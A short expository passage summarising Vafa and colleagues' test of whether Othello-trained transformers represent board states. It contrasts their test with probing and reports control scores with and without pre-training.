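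Vafa and colleagues argue that their test has an advantage over probing, because a probe may find many quantities in the same activations without showing which of them the network uses on a new task. A probe's score can also depend on how the researcher encodes the target, such as the colours of the discs in Othello, whereas their test depends only on which inputs share a state.

Its results still need an untrained control, which Vafa and colleagues ran for Othello. They scored transformers from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect) on two measures. The score for giving the same prediction to move sequences that lead to the same board was 0.70 with pre-training and 0.71 without it. The score for giving different predictions to different boards was 0.62 with pre-training and 0.84 without it. Pre-training improved neither score, but it did help when both transformers were trained to predict which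 colour had more discs, a task that depends only on the board. The pre-trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%.

The pre-trained transformer also distinguished boards with different legal moves better (0.63) than boards with the same legal moves (0.46). Vafa and colleagues suggest that it had learned to group boards by their legal moves, which is all it needed to produce a legal next move.
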